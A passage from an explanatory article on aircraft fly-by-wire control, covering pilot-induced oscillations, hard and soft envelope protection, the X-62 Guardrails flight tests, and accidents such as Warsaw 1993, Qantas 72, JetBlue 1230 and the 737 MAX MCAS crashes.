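Later in the programme, Saab modified the control laws again to restore some of the agility. Its analysis showed that full stick in pitch and roll together could saturate the actuators and make the aircraft depart from controlled flight. The company decided to keep flying because only a few test aircraft were involved and it expected to control how pilots flew them. It had defined a solution for the production aircraft some months before the second accident.

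That accident happened in 1993 during a display over the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot rolled sharply to wings level to accelerate past the crowd. The command drove the control surfaces to the end of their travel and then to their rate limit, and the aircraft rolled further than he expected. He reversed the stick, which again commanded more than the actuators could deliver. The delay between pitch stick and pitch acceleration, normally less than 0.1 seconds, rose to about 0.8 seconds. The stabilizing feedback no longer worked and the nose pitched up steeply. The pilot ejected 5.9 seconds after the trouble began, and neither he nor anyone on the ground was hurt.

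Elgcrona and Kullberg describe the second accident as a roll oscillation, whereas the National Research Council uses it as an example of a non-oscillatory event. In 5.9 seconds there was hardly time to tell the difference. The period of an oscillation in the crossover model is four times the delay, so a delay of 0.8 seconds gives a period of at least 3.2 seconds, and fewer than two cycles would fit. In both accounts, the aircraft's response no longer matched what the pilot intended.

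Saab's long-term remedy was to make the actuator reverse as soon as the pilot reversed the stick. Early assessments showed that the aircraft remained under control both when the pilot pumped the stick and when he let go of it. But the aircraft responded less to sudden stick inputs, which made it less agile.

### Remedies and their costs

In the worked example, doubling the actuator's rate limit to 120 degrees per second would remove the lag at a demand of 20 degrees. But moving a surface twice as fast against the same air load takes twice the power, which requires larger, heavier pumps and actuators. A large enough demand would still saturate the faster actuator.

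Engineers can instead lower the stick's sensitivity, so that the same movement commands a smaller response. Shweyk and Weltz, of Boeing, describe doing this after the C-17 transport suffered roll oscillations during approach and landing. Their revised control laws reduced both the gain and the authority of the roll command, and made the stick's response more even across its travel. Like the first Gripen fix, this reduces manoeuvrability all the time to prevent a rare event. The Shuttle's filter, by contrast, reduced the stick's sensitivity only when it detected an oscillation.

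Saab's remedy recovers the lost phase, and so does a similar method that Ralph A'Harrah of NASA proposed. A conventional saturated surface keeps moving in the old direction until the demand comes back to meet it, but A'Harrah's logic reverses the surface as soon as the demand reverses. The German aerospace centre DLR tested this logic in 1992 in an aircraft with a deliberately slowed elevator command. With the normal system, the pilot's attempts to follow a target pitch angle led to a growing oscillation, and the safety pilot took over after about 50 seconds. With the new logic, no oscillation developed, although the slow elevator still caused large tracking errors. The drawback is that the surface reverses before it reaches the demanded position, so the software has to bring it smoothly back into line with the demand once the rapid movements stop.

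Klyde's own remedy warns the pilot. It compares the control surface's position with where the surface would be if the actuator had no rate limit. When the gap becomes too large, a motor makes the stick harder to move, and the computer reduces the pilot's command. Test pilots tried the system in a Learjet that can imitate other aircraft, and the two measures together significantly reduced losses of control. However, the aircraft needs a powered stick, and the pilot gets less response when he may urgently need it.

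Klyde later extended the method to adaptive control systems, which adjust after damage or a failure but can also provoke oscillations. Pilots preferred versions that kept the aircraft's response linear or nearly linear. With some of these, they performed nearly as well after a simulated failure as in the undamaged aircraft.

A pilot who recognizes the oscillation can leave the control loop by holding the stick still or releasing it. Test crews need to know in advance which will work. Norton reports that on the F-111 bomber, a released stick sometimes swung from stop to stop by itself, so the safe method was to hold it in the centre and slow down. Neither holding nor releasing the stick helps much if the aircraft is a few metres above the ground and already descending too fast.

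### Why testing often missed the problem

Gentle test flying doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't saturate the actuators, and a ground simulator can hide it too. After Enterprise's fifth flight, NASA had pilots land a simulated orbiter both in a moving-base ground simulator and in an aircraft programmed to respond like the orbiter. Powers reports very little tendency to oscillate in the ground simulator and much more in the aircraft.

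A ground simulator with better vertical motion narrowed the difference but didn't remove it, even though the pilots had to correct a 150-foot sideways offset from a height of 100 feet and then handle a strong vertical gust. Powers concluded that only flight could reliably test the landing, but that even the in-flight simulator lacked the urgency of a real landing.

In other cases testing did reveal the problem, and the programme went ahead anyway. An in-flight simulation had shown that the YF-16 fighter prototype was prone to oscillation in roll, but the team overlooked the result. During a fast taxi run in 1974 the aircraft began rocking so violently that the pilot took off to regain control. Earlier studies had also predicted the Shuttle's oscillation, and Saab knew about the Gripen's weakness before both crashes. By contrast, engineers on Israel's Lavi fighter found oscillation problems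 in a moving-base simulator, corrected them before the first flight, and saw none in flight.

Disagreement among specialists made it easier for managers to delay. At the AGARD workshop, specialists using rival criteria reached different conclusions about the same incident, and each criterion seemed to work best when its inventor applied it. One criterion had predicted undesirable characteristics in an experimental F-15. Dave Moorhouse, who presented the aircraft's results, said that testing had not revealed them, but after the workshop he went back through the flight data and found them.

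The workshop's editor recommended testing designs with a crude mathematical model of a pilot that pushes or pulls the stick abruptly each time the motion reverses. Several participants had noticed that real pilots fly much like this in a severe oscillation. The test deliberately saturates the actuators, which counters the common defence that no pilot will ever fly that way. Two years after the workshop report appeared, the National Research Council found that development practice still did not prevent these oscillations or ensure that anyone would recognize them.

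Engineers have since become better at recognizing these oscillations. Klyde developed a measure of how far the aircraft lags at the frequency where the pilot is moving the stick most strongly. Engineers can apply it during a flight test or afterwards. It agreed with the pilots' own ratings in 23 of 26 flight cases, and after examining the three disagreements, Klyde concluded that the measure had worked as intended. All 26 cases came from one flight-test database, so the boundary between safe and dangerous oscillations still needs checking on other aircraft.

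His methods address Category II oscillations. Oscillations that begin when the control law changes, as on the YF-22, depend so much on the individual design that general methods are hard to develop. Klyde expects these oscillations to matter for electric aircraft that take off vertically, because such aircraft may change control modes three or more times between hover and cruise.

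## How does envelope protection limit the pilot?

Stein's advice to limit what the operator can command applies to stable aircraft too, because their pilots can still stall the wing or overload the structure. Pilots call the region inside the limits the flight envelope. Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot can't override while the protection is active. Boeing uses soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by pushing or pulling harder.

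### Building a limit into a control law

The simplest limit is a clamp on the command. Under a load-factor law, the pilot uses the stick to command g. If the structure is built for 2.5 g, the computer reduces any larger command to 2.5 g before passing it to the rest of the control law, however hard the pilot pulls.

Limiting the angle of attack takes another step, because in normal flight the pilot isn't commanding an angle. Lombaerts, Looye and colleagues (2016), in *Design and Piloted Simulator Evaluation of Adaptive Safe Flight Envelope Protection Algorithm*, describe a control law for a simulated A320-type airliner that works out the angle each commanded load factor would need:

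α = W · n / (C · ½ρV²S)

Here n is the commanded load factor, W the weight, ρ the air density, V the airspeed and S the wing area. C is the lift coefficient the wing gains per degree. The law clamps n first, then α, and then turns the result into a pitch-rate command.

The two limits matter at different speeds. Suppose an airliner at 150 knots needs an angle of attack of 8 degrees, measured from the zero-lift angle, to support its weight, and its limit is 12.5 degrees.

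| Airspeed | Load factor the wing can produce at 12.5° | What full back stick gives |
|---|---|---|
| 120 knots | 1.0 g | 1.0 g, with nothing to spare |
| 150 knots | 1.6 g | 1.6 g |
| 190 knots | 2.5 g | 2.5 g |
| 250 knots | 4.3 g | 2.5 g |

Below 190 knots the angle-of-attack limit stops the pilot, and above it the load-factor limit does.

Neither clamp works for airspeed, because the stick doesn't command speed directly. To limit speed, the computer has to add its own command, such as nose-up when the aircraft is going too fast. This is a stronger intervention than a clamp, because the aircraft does something the pilot never requested.

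### The A320's limits

The A320 family has protections of all these types. The values below apply in normal law, the control law that runs when everything works.

| Quantity | Limit | What the pilot notices |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 to +2.5 g, or 0 to +2 g with the slats (panels on the wing's leading edge) extended | Further stick movement adds no more g |
| Pitch attitude | 15° nose down to 30° nose up, with the upper limit falling to 25° at low speed | The nose stops rising or falling |
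| Bank | 67° | Above 33° the pilot must hold the stick over |
| High speed | Begins near 350 knots or Mach 0.82, whichever comes first | The nose rises, and the pilot can't prevent it |
| Angle of attack | Three thresholds that depend on flap and slat setting | See below |

Up to 33 degrees of bank, the stick commands a roll rate, and the aircraft keeps its bank when the pilot lets go. Beyond 33 degrees, the stick commands the bank angle, so the aircraft rolls back to 33 degrees when the pilot releases it. Full sideways stick gives 67 degrees. The load-factor limit would restrict level turns to about the same bank anyway, because a level turn needs a load factor of 1/cos(bank), which reaches 2.5 g at 66 degrees.

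The lowest angle-of-attack threshold is alpha-prot. Above it, the stick commands angle of attack instead of load factor, and automatic trim stops raising the nose. With the stick centred, the aircraft settles at alpha-prot and stays there until the pilot pushes forward.

At the next threshold, alpha-floor, the autothrottle sets full take-off thrust, wherever the thrust levers are and even if the autothrottle was off. This thrust setting remains until the pilot disconnects the autothrottle.

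The last threshold is alpha-max, the largest angle of attack the pilot can command, which is slightly below the stall angle. Full back stick gives exactly this angle.

A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside ahead can therefore pull the stick to its stop and hold it there. At high speed the aircraft pulls 2.5 g. As it slows, the angle of attack rises to alpha-max and the wing produces nearly all the lift it can without stalling. The pilot doesn't have to find the edge of the stall by feel, which is hard to do precisely in a conventional aircraft, where a frightened pilot can easily pull too far.

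However, maximum lift does not guarantee a climb. If the engines can't overcome the drag at that angle of attack, the aircraft descends with the stick fully back. The nose may even drop while the pilot is pulling back. In a desktop simulation by Lombaerts and colleagues, the aircraft slowed until it reached its maximum angle of attack. The control law then began to push the nose down to prevent a stall.

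### The Boeing 777's limits

Boeing designed the 777 to respond much like an aircraft with mechanical controls, and its protections act mainly through the forces on the control column and wheel. When the aircraft slows to about its minimum manoeuvring speed, the computers block nose-up trim. The pilot can then fly slower only by continuing to pull on the column, and the force needed increases towards the stall. A stick shaker then vibrates the column as a warning. If the crew has armed the autothrottle but not engaged it, it switches on automatically and adds thrust.

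Overspeed protection prevents the pilot from trimming the aircraft to a speed above its operating limit, so the pilot has to keep pushing forward on the controls to stay above that limit.

Bank-angle protection begins at about 35 degrees. The computers turn the wheel back towards level, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to a bank of 30 degrees or less. A pilot who wants a steeper turn holds the wheel against that force. Turning the wheel fully still moves the roll surfaces fully, whereas an Airbus pilot near 67 degrees of bank can't command full movement.

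The 777 also has a switch on the overhead panel that disconnects the primary flight computers. The pilot's controls then send signals straight to the electronics that drive the actuators. Because the switch removes the augmentation along with the protections, it is useful only on an airframe that a person can fly without help, which rules out one as unstable as the X-29. Airbus crews have no equivalent switch, but they can force their aircraft out of normal law by turning off two of its air-data units.

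Designers disagree about hard and soft limits because they disagree about whom to trust in an emergency, but the two kinds of limit also give the pilot different feedback. On the 777, the force on the column grows as the aircraft goes further past the limit, so the pilot can feel how far past it is. An Airbus sidestick does not provide this cue.

### What is left after a failure

Envelope protection depends on accurate measurements. If two angle-of-attack sensors disagree, the computer may be unable to determine which is right, and a wrong reading could make it push the nose down in level flight, as has happened in several accidents. Designers therefore let the computers switch to simpler control laws that need less information.

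According to Airbus, the protections in normal law remain after any single system failure, but some combinations of failures remove some or all of them. The A320 and the larger A330 use the same sequence of laws. The triggers in this table are examples from the A330.

| Law | Typical trigger | What the stick commands in pitch | Protections left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | None | Load factor | All |
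| Alternate | Faults in two air-data or inertial units, or both engines out | Load factor | Load factor, and sometimes others |
| Direct | Loss of all three inertial units or all primary computers | Elevator position | None |
| Mechanical backup | Total loss of the electrical flight controls | Nothing; the crew uses the trim wheel and rudder pedals | None |

Sources differ about alternate law because it has more than one form. Lombaerts and colleagues give a simple version, in which the aircraft loses angle-of-attack and bank protection and keeps only the load-factor limit. The A330 has two alternate laws. The milder one also keeps bank protection, while the other loses both bank protection and the pitch-attitude limits. On the A320, a gentle nose-down tendency at low speed replaces the angle-of-attack limit in most cases. The pilot can override it and stall the aircraft, so the low-speed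 protection of an Airbus in alternate law is closer to Boeing's soft limit.

Alternate law can be deceptive because the aircraft still feels normal in pitch. The stick still commands load factor and the trim is still automatic, so a small pull works as it does in normal law. But full back stick, which was safe in normal law, can now stall the wing. The crew has to learn of the change from a message and from amber crosses that replace the limit marks on the attitude display.

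In direct law, stick position sets elevator position, and the pilot has to trim by hand. An A320 in alternate law switches to direct law when the crew lowers the landing gear, so the pilot lands with the least familiar controls.

The 777 has a shorter sequence of fallback modes. In secondary mode, the controls work much as usual but without envelope protection. Direct mode also removes the remaining help from the primary computers. If all electrical power fails, cables to the tailplane trim and a few wing spoilers let the crew hold the aircraft level while they try to restore power. Losing a soft limit matters less to a 777 pilot than losing a hard limit would, because the pilot always had to consider the stall when pulling the control fully back.

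### The F-16 and the deep stall

The F-16 has a hard limiter that holds the angle of attack to about 25 degrees, because the bare airframe would otherwise pitch up out of control. The limiter works by moving the tail, which needs airflow to be effective. If a pilot loses too much speed in a steep climb, the nose can swing past the limit while the tail is too weak to stop it.

Test pilots found that the aircraft could then settle into a deep stall, falling almost flat at an angle of attack of about 50 to 60 degrees. At that angle the pitching forces balance, and even full nose-down tail can't lower the nose. The computer was already commanding full nose-down tail, as it should above the angle-of-attack limit, and it ignored the pilot's stick in pitch, so the pilot had no other way to bring the nose down.

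The recovery uses the small pitching oscillation that remains in the stall. If the pilot pulls as the nose rises and pushes as it falls, the swings grow until one brings the nose down far enough for the aircraft to start flying again. This deliberate pilot-induced oscillation requires pulling the nose up at twice the permitted angle of attack, which the limiter was designed to prevent.

General Dynamics added a manual pitch override, a switch the pilot holds down to regain control of the tail when the aircraft is above the angle-of-attack limit. Later aircraft also had a larger tail. The limiter's rule had been sensible at every instant, since more nose-down tail is normally the right response to too much angle of attack. It failed because recovery had to begin with a nose-up movement, and the designers had given the pilot no way to make one.

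### Guardrails on the X-62

A clamp is enough when the limited quantity follows the stick almost at once, but altitude and position respond more slowly. An aircraft diving toward a minimum altitude has to begin its pull-up well before it gets there, so the computer has to predict how much altitude the recovery will take.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a general method for this and its flight test on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that the US Air Force uses to try out experimental control software. The designer first chooses a backup manoeuvre, which on the VISTA was a level 180-degree turn. While the pilot flies, the computer repeatedly simulates what would happen if the backup began now. If the simulated aircraft stays within every limit and finishes the turn, the present state is safe. The safe states don't cover all of the permitted airspace,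 because at some points inside the boundary the aircraft is already too close to it to turn back in time.

A turn at speed V and bank angle φ has a radius of V²/(g · tan φ). At 200 metres per second (about 390 knots) and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at a forbidden zone 2 kilometres ahead is still outside it, but a backup manoeuvre at 60 degrees of bank can no longer keep it out. A turn at 75 degrees could, because its radius is only 1.1 kilometres, but it would pull nearly 4 g. The size of the safe set therefore depends on how hard the backup manoeuvre is allowed to be.

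The line drawn earlier for the unstable pitch model is the edge of such a set. Beyond that line, no elevator movement could recover the aircraft. The backup in that example was full nose-down elevator.

Guardrails, as the system is called, doesn't wait for the edge and then seize the controls. It blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · backup

λ = e^(−βh)

The margin h is the smallest distance from any limit along the simulated backup path. The designer picks β. Far inside the safe set, λ is nearly zero and the pilot flies normally. At the edge, λ is one and the backup has full control, and the computer keeps λ at one past the edge.

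If the margin is measured in seconds and β is 0.2, the backup's share of control is 2 percent at a margin of 20 seconds, 14 percent at 10 seconds and 37 percent at 5 seconds. If the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards the boundary and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it, the two cancel at a margin of about 2 seconds. The pilot still has a third of the control at that point, but full stick only stops the aircraft from rolling away from the boundary.

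The Air Force Test Pilot School flew fourteen scenarios over five flights at Edwards between 9 and 20 September 2024. An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, but in these tests a human flew it, with instructions to try to break the limits.

The pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then to dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. λ never quite reached one, and it fell quickly to zero when the pilot turned away from the ceiling, so the system resisted only movement towards a limit. In a test with a geofence, a vertical boundary in the air, the system turned the aircraft parallel to the boundary. The pilot then commanded hard rolls into it for about 25 seconds, but the aircraft kept going straight.

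Later tests combined the geofence, the altitude floor and a load-factor limit of 4 g. In one test, the pilot tried to cross the geofence twice and reached the floor during the second attempt. The pilot pulled hard to stay above the floor, and the system allowed the pull-up but held its command to 4 g. In another test, which lasted ten minutes, the pilot deliberately tried to violate the limits several times.

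Singletary and colleagues report success on every test point, although the aircraft exceeded the load-factor limit by fractions of a g. They enforced that limit with a plain clamp, which would have been exact if the aircraft had followed its commands with the simple lag they assumed. The real response overshot, but a small margin on the clamp would have kept the aircraft within the limit.

In the altitude tests, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down while the pilot kept pushing it towards the altitude floor. As the backup raised the aircraft, the margin grew and the pilot regained a larger share of control, then pushed it down again. Favouring the backup more strongly would reduce the bobbing but take more control from the pilot near the limit, and the team had decided to preserve that control. The system also began to intervene a long way from the floor, which reduced the airspace the pilot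 could use.

The safety proof applies to a simple model of the aircraft, which treats the F-16 as a point mass in still air with no angle of attack or sideslip and leaves out changes in airspeed. The aircraft lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and the team lists limits on angle of attack and pitch among its future work. Nothing in the system as flown would have kept the aircraft out of a deep stall. The lead author also runs a company that sells this kind of technology. The tests are good evidence that blending works against a determined human in clear air, but fourteen scenarios are too few to show much about rare failures.

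### What test pilots thought of hard protection

A limit can work perfectly and still confuse the pilot. In *FAA Fly-By-Wire Research Program*, Lotterio, McMahon and colleagues (2016) studied this for the FAA with five test pilots in a simulator of a twin-aisle airliner. Four pilots came from Calspan, the research company that built the simulator, and the fifth, from the FAA, flew only some of the tests. The FAA provided a control system with hard limits on angle of attack and speed.

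The system was highly effective at keeping the aircraft inside its envelope. The pilots followed display targets that led them into the limits. In the speed tests, the aircraft settled at about 165 knots with the stick fully back and about 400 knots with it fully forward, and no pilot could push it beyond those speeds.

The pilots' opinions of it varied much more. Three of them graded the speed protection from 1 to 5. One gave mostly 4s and 5s, and another gave 3s and 4s but was unsure what the system would do once he released the stick. The third graded its predictability at 1 in the low-speed tests, said he felt disconnected from the aircraft, and called one transition "ridiculous and scary". Pilots who had flown large, heavily automated transports liked it better, which could mean that the others would have come to like it with practice, or that people stop noticing what they are used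 to.

Much of the trouble arose because the display didn't clearly show which mode the control system was in, so when the aircraft stopped following the stick, the pilots couldn't tell why. The pilots also said they would sometimes want to override a limit, particularly when it stopped them well before they expected.

In separate tests, the pilots compared ways of protecting an aircraft through the stick. One was a flat zone near the end of the stick's travel, where further movement had no added effect. Another made the stick less sensitive, so that full travel commanded exactly the maximum load factor. The pilots preferred a stick shaker to either, even though it would let them exceed the limit by accident. They valued a predictable response and full control more than a guarantee of staying within the limit.

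The FAA's system had a related fault. It fitted the limits into the stick's travel by making the response gentle near the centre and steeper further out. This gave excellent protection, but in ordinary flying, far from any danger, it made the nose harder to control precisely and encouraged pitch oscillations.

These findings come from a handful of pilots in a simulator that didn't move, so the pilots couldn't feel the g that a real pull-up would produce. The tests also left out manoeuvres that combined pitch and roll. The findings are better evidence about which cues pilots missed than about whether hard limits are safer.

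### Limits the pilot can feel

A powered sidestick could give an Airbus-style aircraft the force cues that Boeing provides through the column, while keeping the hard limit. Lombaerts and colleagues tried this together with limits that change with the condition of the aircraft.

Airbus stores an alpha-max value for each flap and slat setting. Ice can make the wings stall at an angle below this hard limit, which then no longer prevents the stall. The experimental system estimates in flight how much lift the wings can produce and recalculates the limits. The airliner in the first example can fly no slower than 120 knots. If ice removes a quarter of its maximum lift, that minimum rises to 139 knots. At 150 knots, the steepest level turn it can hold falls from 50 degrees of bank to 31.

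Even the new law would not have fully protected this aircraft. It always lets the pilot bank to 33 degrees, even when this would cause a stall, as Lombaerts and colleagues acknowledge.

The stick stiffens to warn the pilot as the aircraft approaches a stall, then shakes if the speed falls further. For load factor and overspeed, it only stiffens. The computer also predicts speed and load factor slightly ahead, and gives the warning earlier when either is changing fast. The pilot needs time to feel the warning and act on it, and in a hard pull-up the margin can disappear within that time.

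Seven airline pilots, all qualified on the A330 and averaging about 9,700 flight hours, flew the system in a moving simulator at Delft University. In one scenario, ice built up slowly on the approach to Amsterdam while gusts made the change harder to notice. In the other, they met wind shear on the approach to Nice. Half flew the conventional system first, and half flew the new one first.

The team concluded that the new system supported the crews significantly, but also said that seven pilots were too few for a full statistical analysis. The new configuration changed the limits, the display and the stick together. The pilots may well have benefited from feeling the limit through the stick, but this comparison can't separate that benefit from the benefits of seeing the limit on the display or having the right limit.

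## What does the accident record show?

Airlines have now made hundreds of millions of flights with envelope protection, and their accident record can help show whether it saves lives in a way that simulator trials with a few test pilots can't. Fatal losses of control have become very rare on protected aircraft. Flight computers have also caused accidents, some by acting on false data and others by returning control to a crew that wasn't ready to fly.

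### Loss of control with and without protection

Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958* (2026) sorts Western-built jets into generations. The third, from 1980, has electronic displays and better navigation. The fourth began with the A320 in 1988 and has fly-by-wire with envelope protection. These are the average rates for the ten years to 2025, where a "fatal" accident is one that caused death or serious injury.

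| Accidents per million flights | Third generation (no envelope protection) | Fourth generation (protected) |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal loss of control in flight | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Fatal flight into terrain under control | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| All fatal accidents | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| All aircraft destroyed or written off | 0.44 | 0.10 |

Airbus says envelope protection has helped cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 91 percent. The figure appears to compare the two generations over their whole service lives, because a fall from 0.06 to zero would be a 100 percent cut.

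Luck is unlikely to explain why protected jets had no fatal losses of control in the decade. They made about 21 million flights in 2025 alone. Even if they made only 100 million in the whole decade, a rate of 0.06 per million flights would have produced about six such accidents, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 400.

It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from envelope protection, because newer jets also have fewer accidents of the kinds it does little to prevent. Airbus reports that their rate of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of the runway, is 60 percent lower. If better airlines, training and equipment account for all of that reduction, and reduce loss of control by the same proportion, they would leave 40 percent of the older jets' loss-of-control rate. The newer jets' actual rate is 9 percent of the older jets', so protection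 would still have removed more than three-quarters of what remained. This is only a rough check. Some newer jets have systems that help crews stop on the runway, which would make the correction too large, while better training might reduce loss of control more than runway excursions, which would make it too small.

The two groups also contain very different aircraft. The unprotected group includes old MD-80s and small regional jets along with the recent 737 MAX. Airbus aircraft made 79 percent of the protected group's flights in 2025, but that group also includes Boeing's 777 and 787, so the comparison can't show whether hard limits are safer than soft ones. Comparing the A320 with 737s of the same period would be a closer test, since they are similar in size and often fly the same routes, but Airbus doesn't publish that comparison.

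Counting rules matter when accidents are this rare. Unprotected jets now make about 14 million flights a year, so a rate of 0.06 per million flights amounts to eight or nine accidents in a decade. The two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which automation pushed the nose down, would make up almost a quarter of them if Airbus counts them as losses of control. It may not, because the category excludes accidents due mainly to a system failure. Whether or not Airbus counted the MAX crashes, this exclusion means that the loss-of-control rate for protected aircraft omits any accident that investigators attribute mainly to a faulty computer.

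Airbus also leaves out accidents that investigators have not yet classified, including the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people after a loss of engine thrust. It leaves out test flights too, such as an A320 flight near Perpignan in 2008. The crew was checking the low-speed protection when the aircraft stalled and crashed, killing all seven on board. Two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at the same value, so the computers rejected the third, which was working.

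According to AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025*, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, recorded no loss-of-control accidents that year. This independent count adds little, because it covers all aircraft together. Neither the protected nor the unprotected group had such an accident in 2025, so only longer periods can show a difference between them.

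Airbus itself gives part of the credit for safer flying to regulation, training and safety culture. Envelope protection probably accounts for much of the fall in loss-of-control accidents, since it is designed to prevent them and they fell more than any other type. But the 91 percent figure is better read as an upper estimate of the effect of envelope protection.

### Warsaw, 1993

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Because of a wind shear warning, the crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed. They kept the right wing low against an expected crosswind, but the wind had shifted and was now behind them. Poland's Main Commission for Aircraft Accident Investigation (1994) found that the right wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left wheels nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

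An airliner slows down on the runway with spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes. Spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise to destroy lift and press the wheels onto the runway. Reversers direct engine thrust forward. Deploying spoilers or reversers in flight can be disastrous. Two years before Warsaw, a reverser opened on a Boeing 767 climbing over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. To prevent such deployments, the A320's computers blocked spoilers and reversers until they had evidence that the aircraft was on the ground.

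The reversers needed a load of about 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg. The spoilers, which would have put more weight on the wheels, needed either the same load or wheels spinning at 72 knots before they could deploy. With the left wheels in the air and the right ones skimming over water, the aircraft met neither condition.

The crew could not override the logic. Once the left wheels touched, the spoilers and reversers deployed, and the wheel brakes began to work about four seconds later. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing two people.

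At its average deceleration over the last 1,275 metres, the aircraft would have stopped in about another 300 metres. It had covered 755 metres between the two touchdowns. The commission nevertheless named the crew's decisions in the wind shear as the cause and the aircraft's design as a factor that limited their braking. Both judgements are reasonable, because a slower approach or a firmer landing would have satisfied the logic. Engineers later reduced the required load on each leg to about 2 tonnes.

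The rule worked as designed. Its designers had used strut load and wheel speed to indicate whether the aircraft was on the ground, but the recommended technique for landing in wind shear led to a landing in which both wrongly indicated that it was still in the air.

### Qantas 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia with 315 people on board when its nose dropped sharply and it lost about 700 feet. Unrestrained people and objects hit the ceiling. A second, milder drop followed less than three minutes later. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011), in *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth*, counted 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

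The A330 measures its angle of attack with three sensors, each connected to its own air-data unit. One unit had begun to send brief false values, or spikes. It sometimes labelled altitude data as angle of attack, so 37,000 feet appeared as an angle of 50.6 degrees when the true angle was about 2 degrees.

The flight computers normally averaged two of the sensors and compared each with the middle value of all three. If one differed too much from that value, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then went back to live data. If the disagreement lasted more than a second, they rejected the sensor for the rest of the flight. Neither a single spike nor a long failure therefore did any harm. But if one spike started the 1.2-second hold and another was present when it ended, the computers accepted the false value.

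They then responded as if the aircraft were about to stall. The angle-of-attack protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator, and another function that counters pitch-up added 6 more. The captain pulled back on the stick, at first with no effect. The false command lasted less than two seconds, after which the aircraft responded and he regained control.

The same unit kept setting off false stall and overspeed warnings. The crew could not tell which source was wrong and had no procedure for this fault. They diverted to Learmonth, a remote airfield, and landed without knowing whether the nose would drop again. Airbus soon told crews how to switch off a unit that behaved this way, and then rewrote the rule.

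Redundancy failed even though two good sensors were available throughout, because the logic that combined the sensors' data let one bad source through. The investigators found that the air-data fault had happened only three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. The flaw in that logic had led to a pitch-down only once in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340, so no plausible amount of test flying would have exposed it. The investigators never found what triggered the faulty unit, and could not rule out a high-energy particle from space.

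### JetBlue 1230, 2025

A similar event happened to a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancun to Newark on 30 October 2025. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is still investigating, but its account, republished by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025), describes a pitch excursion at 35,000 feet in smooth air and clear weather. The aircraft lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

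The crew had almost no part in the recovery. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says the pitch-down lasted about four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The upset probably occurred, it says, as control switched between two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands into movements of those surfaces. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue told the FAA that its technicians had traced the upset to the second of these computers and replaced it.

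Airbus suspected that radiation had corrupted the computer's data. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains that a single energetic particle can change a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory or processor. He suspects that such changes are quite common at cruising altitude, but an aircraft rarely shows any effect, because several channels do the same calculation and outvote the one with the error. Software can also protect important values by keeping three copies of each. Daniels, who worked on the A380's landing gear software, guesses that a recent ELAC update, L104, added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the update protected the function's data too weakly.

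Airbus had designed that update to protect against loss of control, according to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*. On 28 November 2025, Airbus warned operators that aircraft with L104 were vulnerable, and European and US regulators issued emergency orders the same day. Operators had to replace or modify the affected computers before the next passenger flight. The problem affected about 6,000 jets (Fortune, 2025), out of some 11,300 A320-family aircraft in operation (The National, 2025). About two-thirds of the affected jets needed only a brief return to the previous software, while hundreds might need new hardware.

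The European regulator, EASA, acted firmly although the cause was uncertain. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July to replace its emergency order, calls the computer's malfunction a "possible contributing factor" and doesn't mention radiation. It still bars L104, because in the worst case an uncommanded elevator movement could overload the structure, but it now allows later software versions. The NTSB has named the software design as a possible factor but has not announced a cause. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that experts disagree over whether radiation or the switchover was responsible. Both could be, since corrupted data could make one computer fail and prompt the switch to the other. The passengers also allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault with these computers, which would make a chance particle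 strike less likely if they can prove this.

### The 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Boeing's 737 MAX has mechanical controls. Its engines are larger than those on earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At high angles of attack they produce extra lift ahead of the centre of gravity, so the control column would feel too light as the aircraft neared a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the whole tailplane to push the nose down in those conditions. MCAS was meant to be a small correction, and it worked only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.

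MCAS originally operated at high speed and could move the tailplane by up to 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where the tailplane has less effect, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS read the angle of attack from a single sensor on each flight. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up, MCAS waited five seconds after the pilot released the switch, then moved the tailplane again if the sensor still showed a high angle.

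Earlier stability augmentation had limited authority, so a pilot could counteract a failed servo. MCAS limited each activation but not their total. If the pilot reverses only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, then after five activations the tailplane is 2.5 degrees further nose-down than at the start, the same as after one unopposed activation. The tailplane also has more effect than the elevator, so if this continues, a pilot pulling on the column will eventually be unable to hold the nose up.

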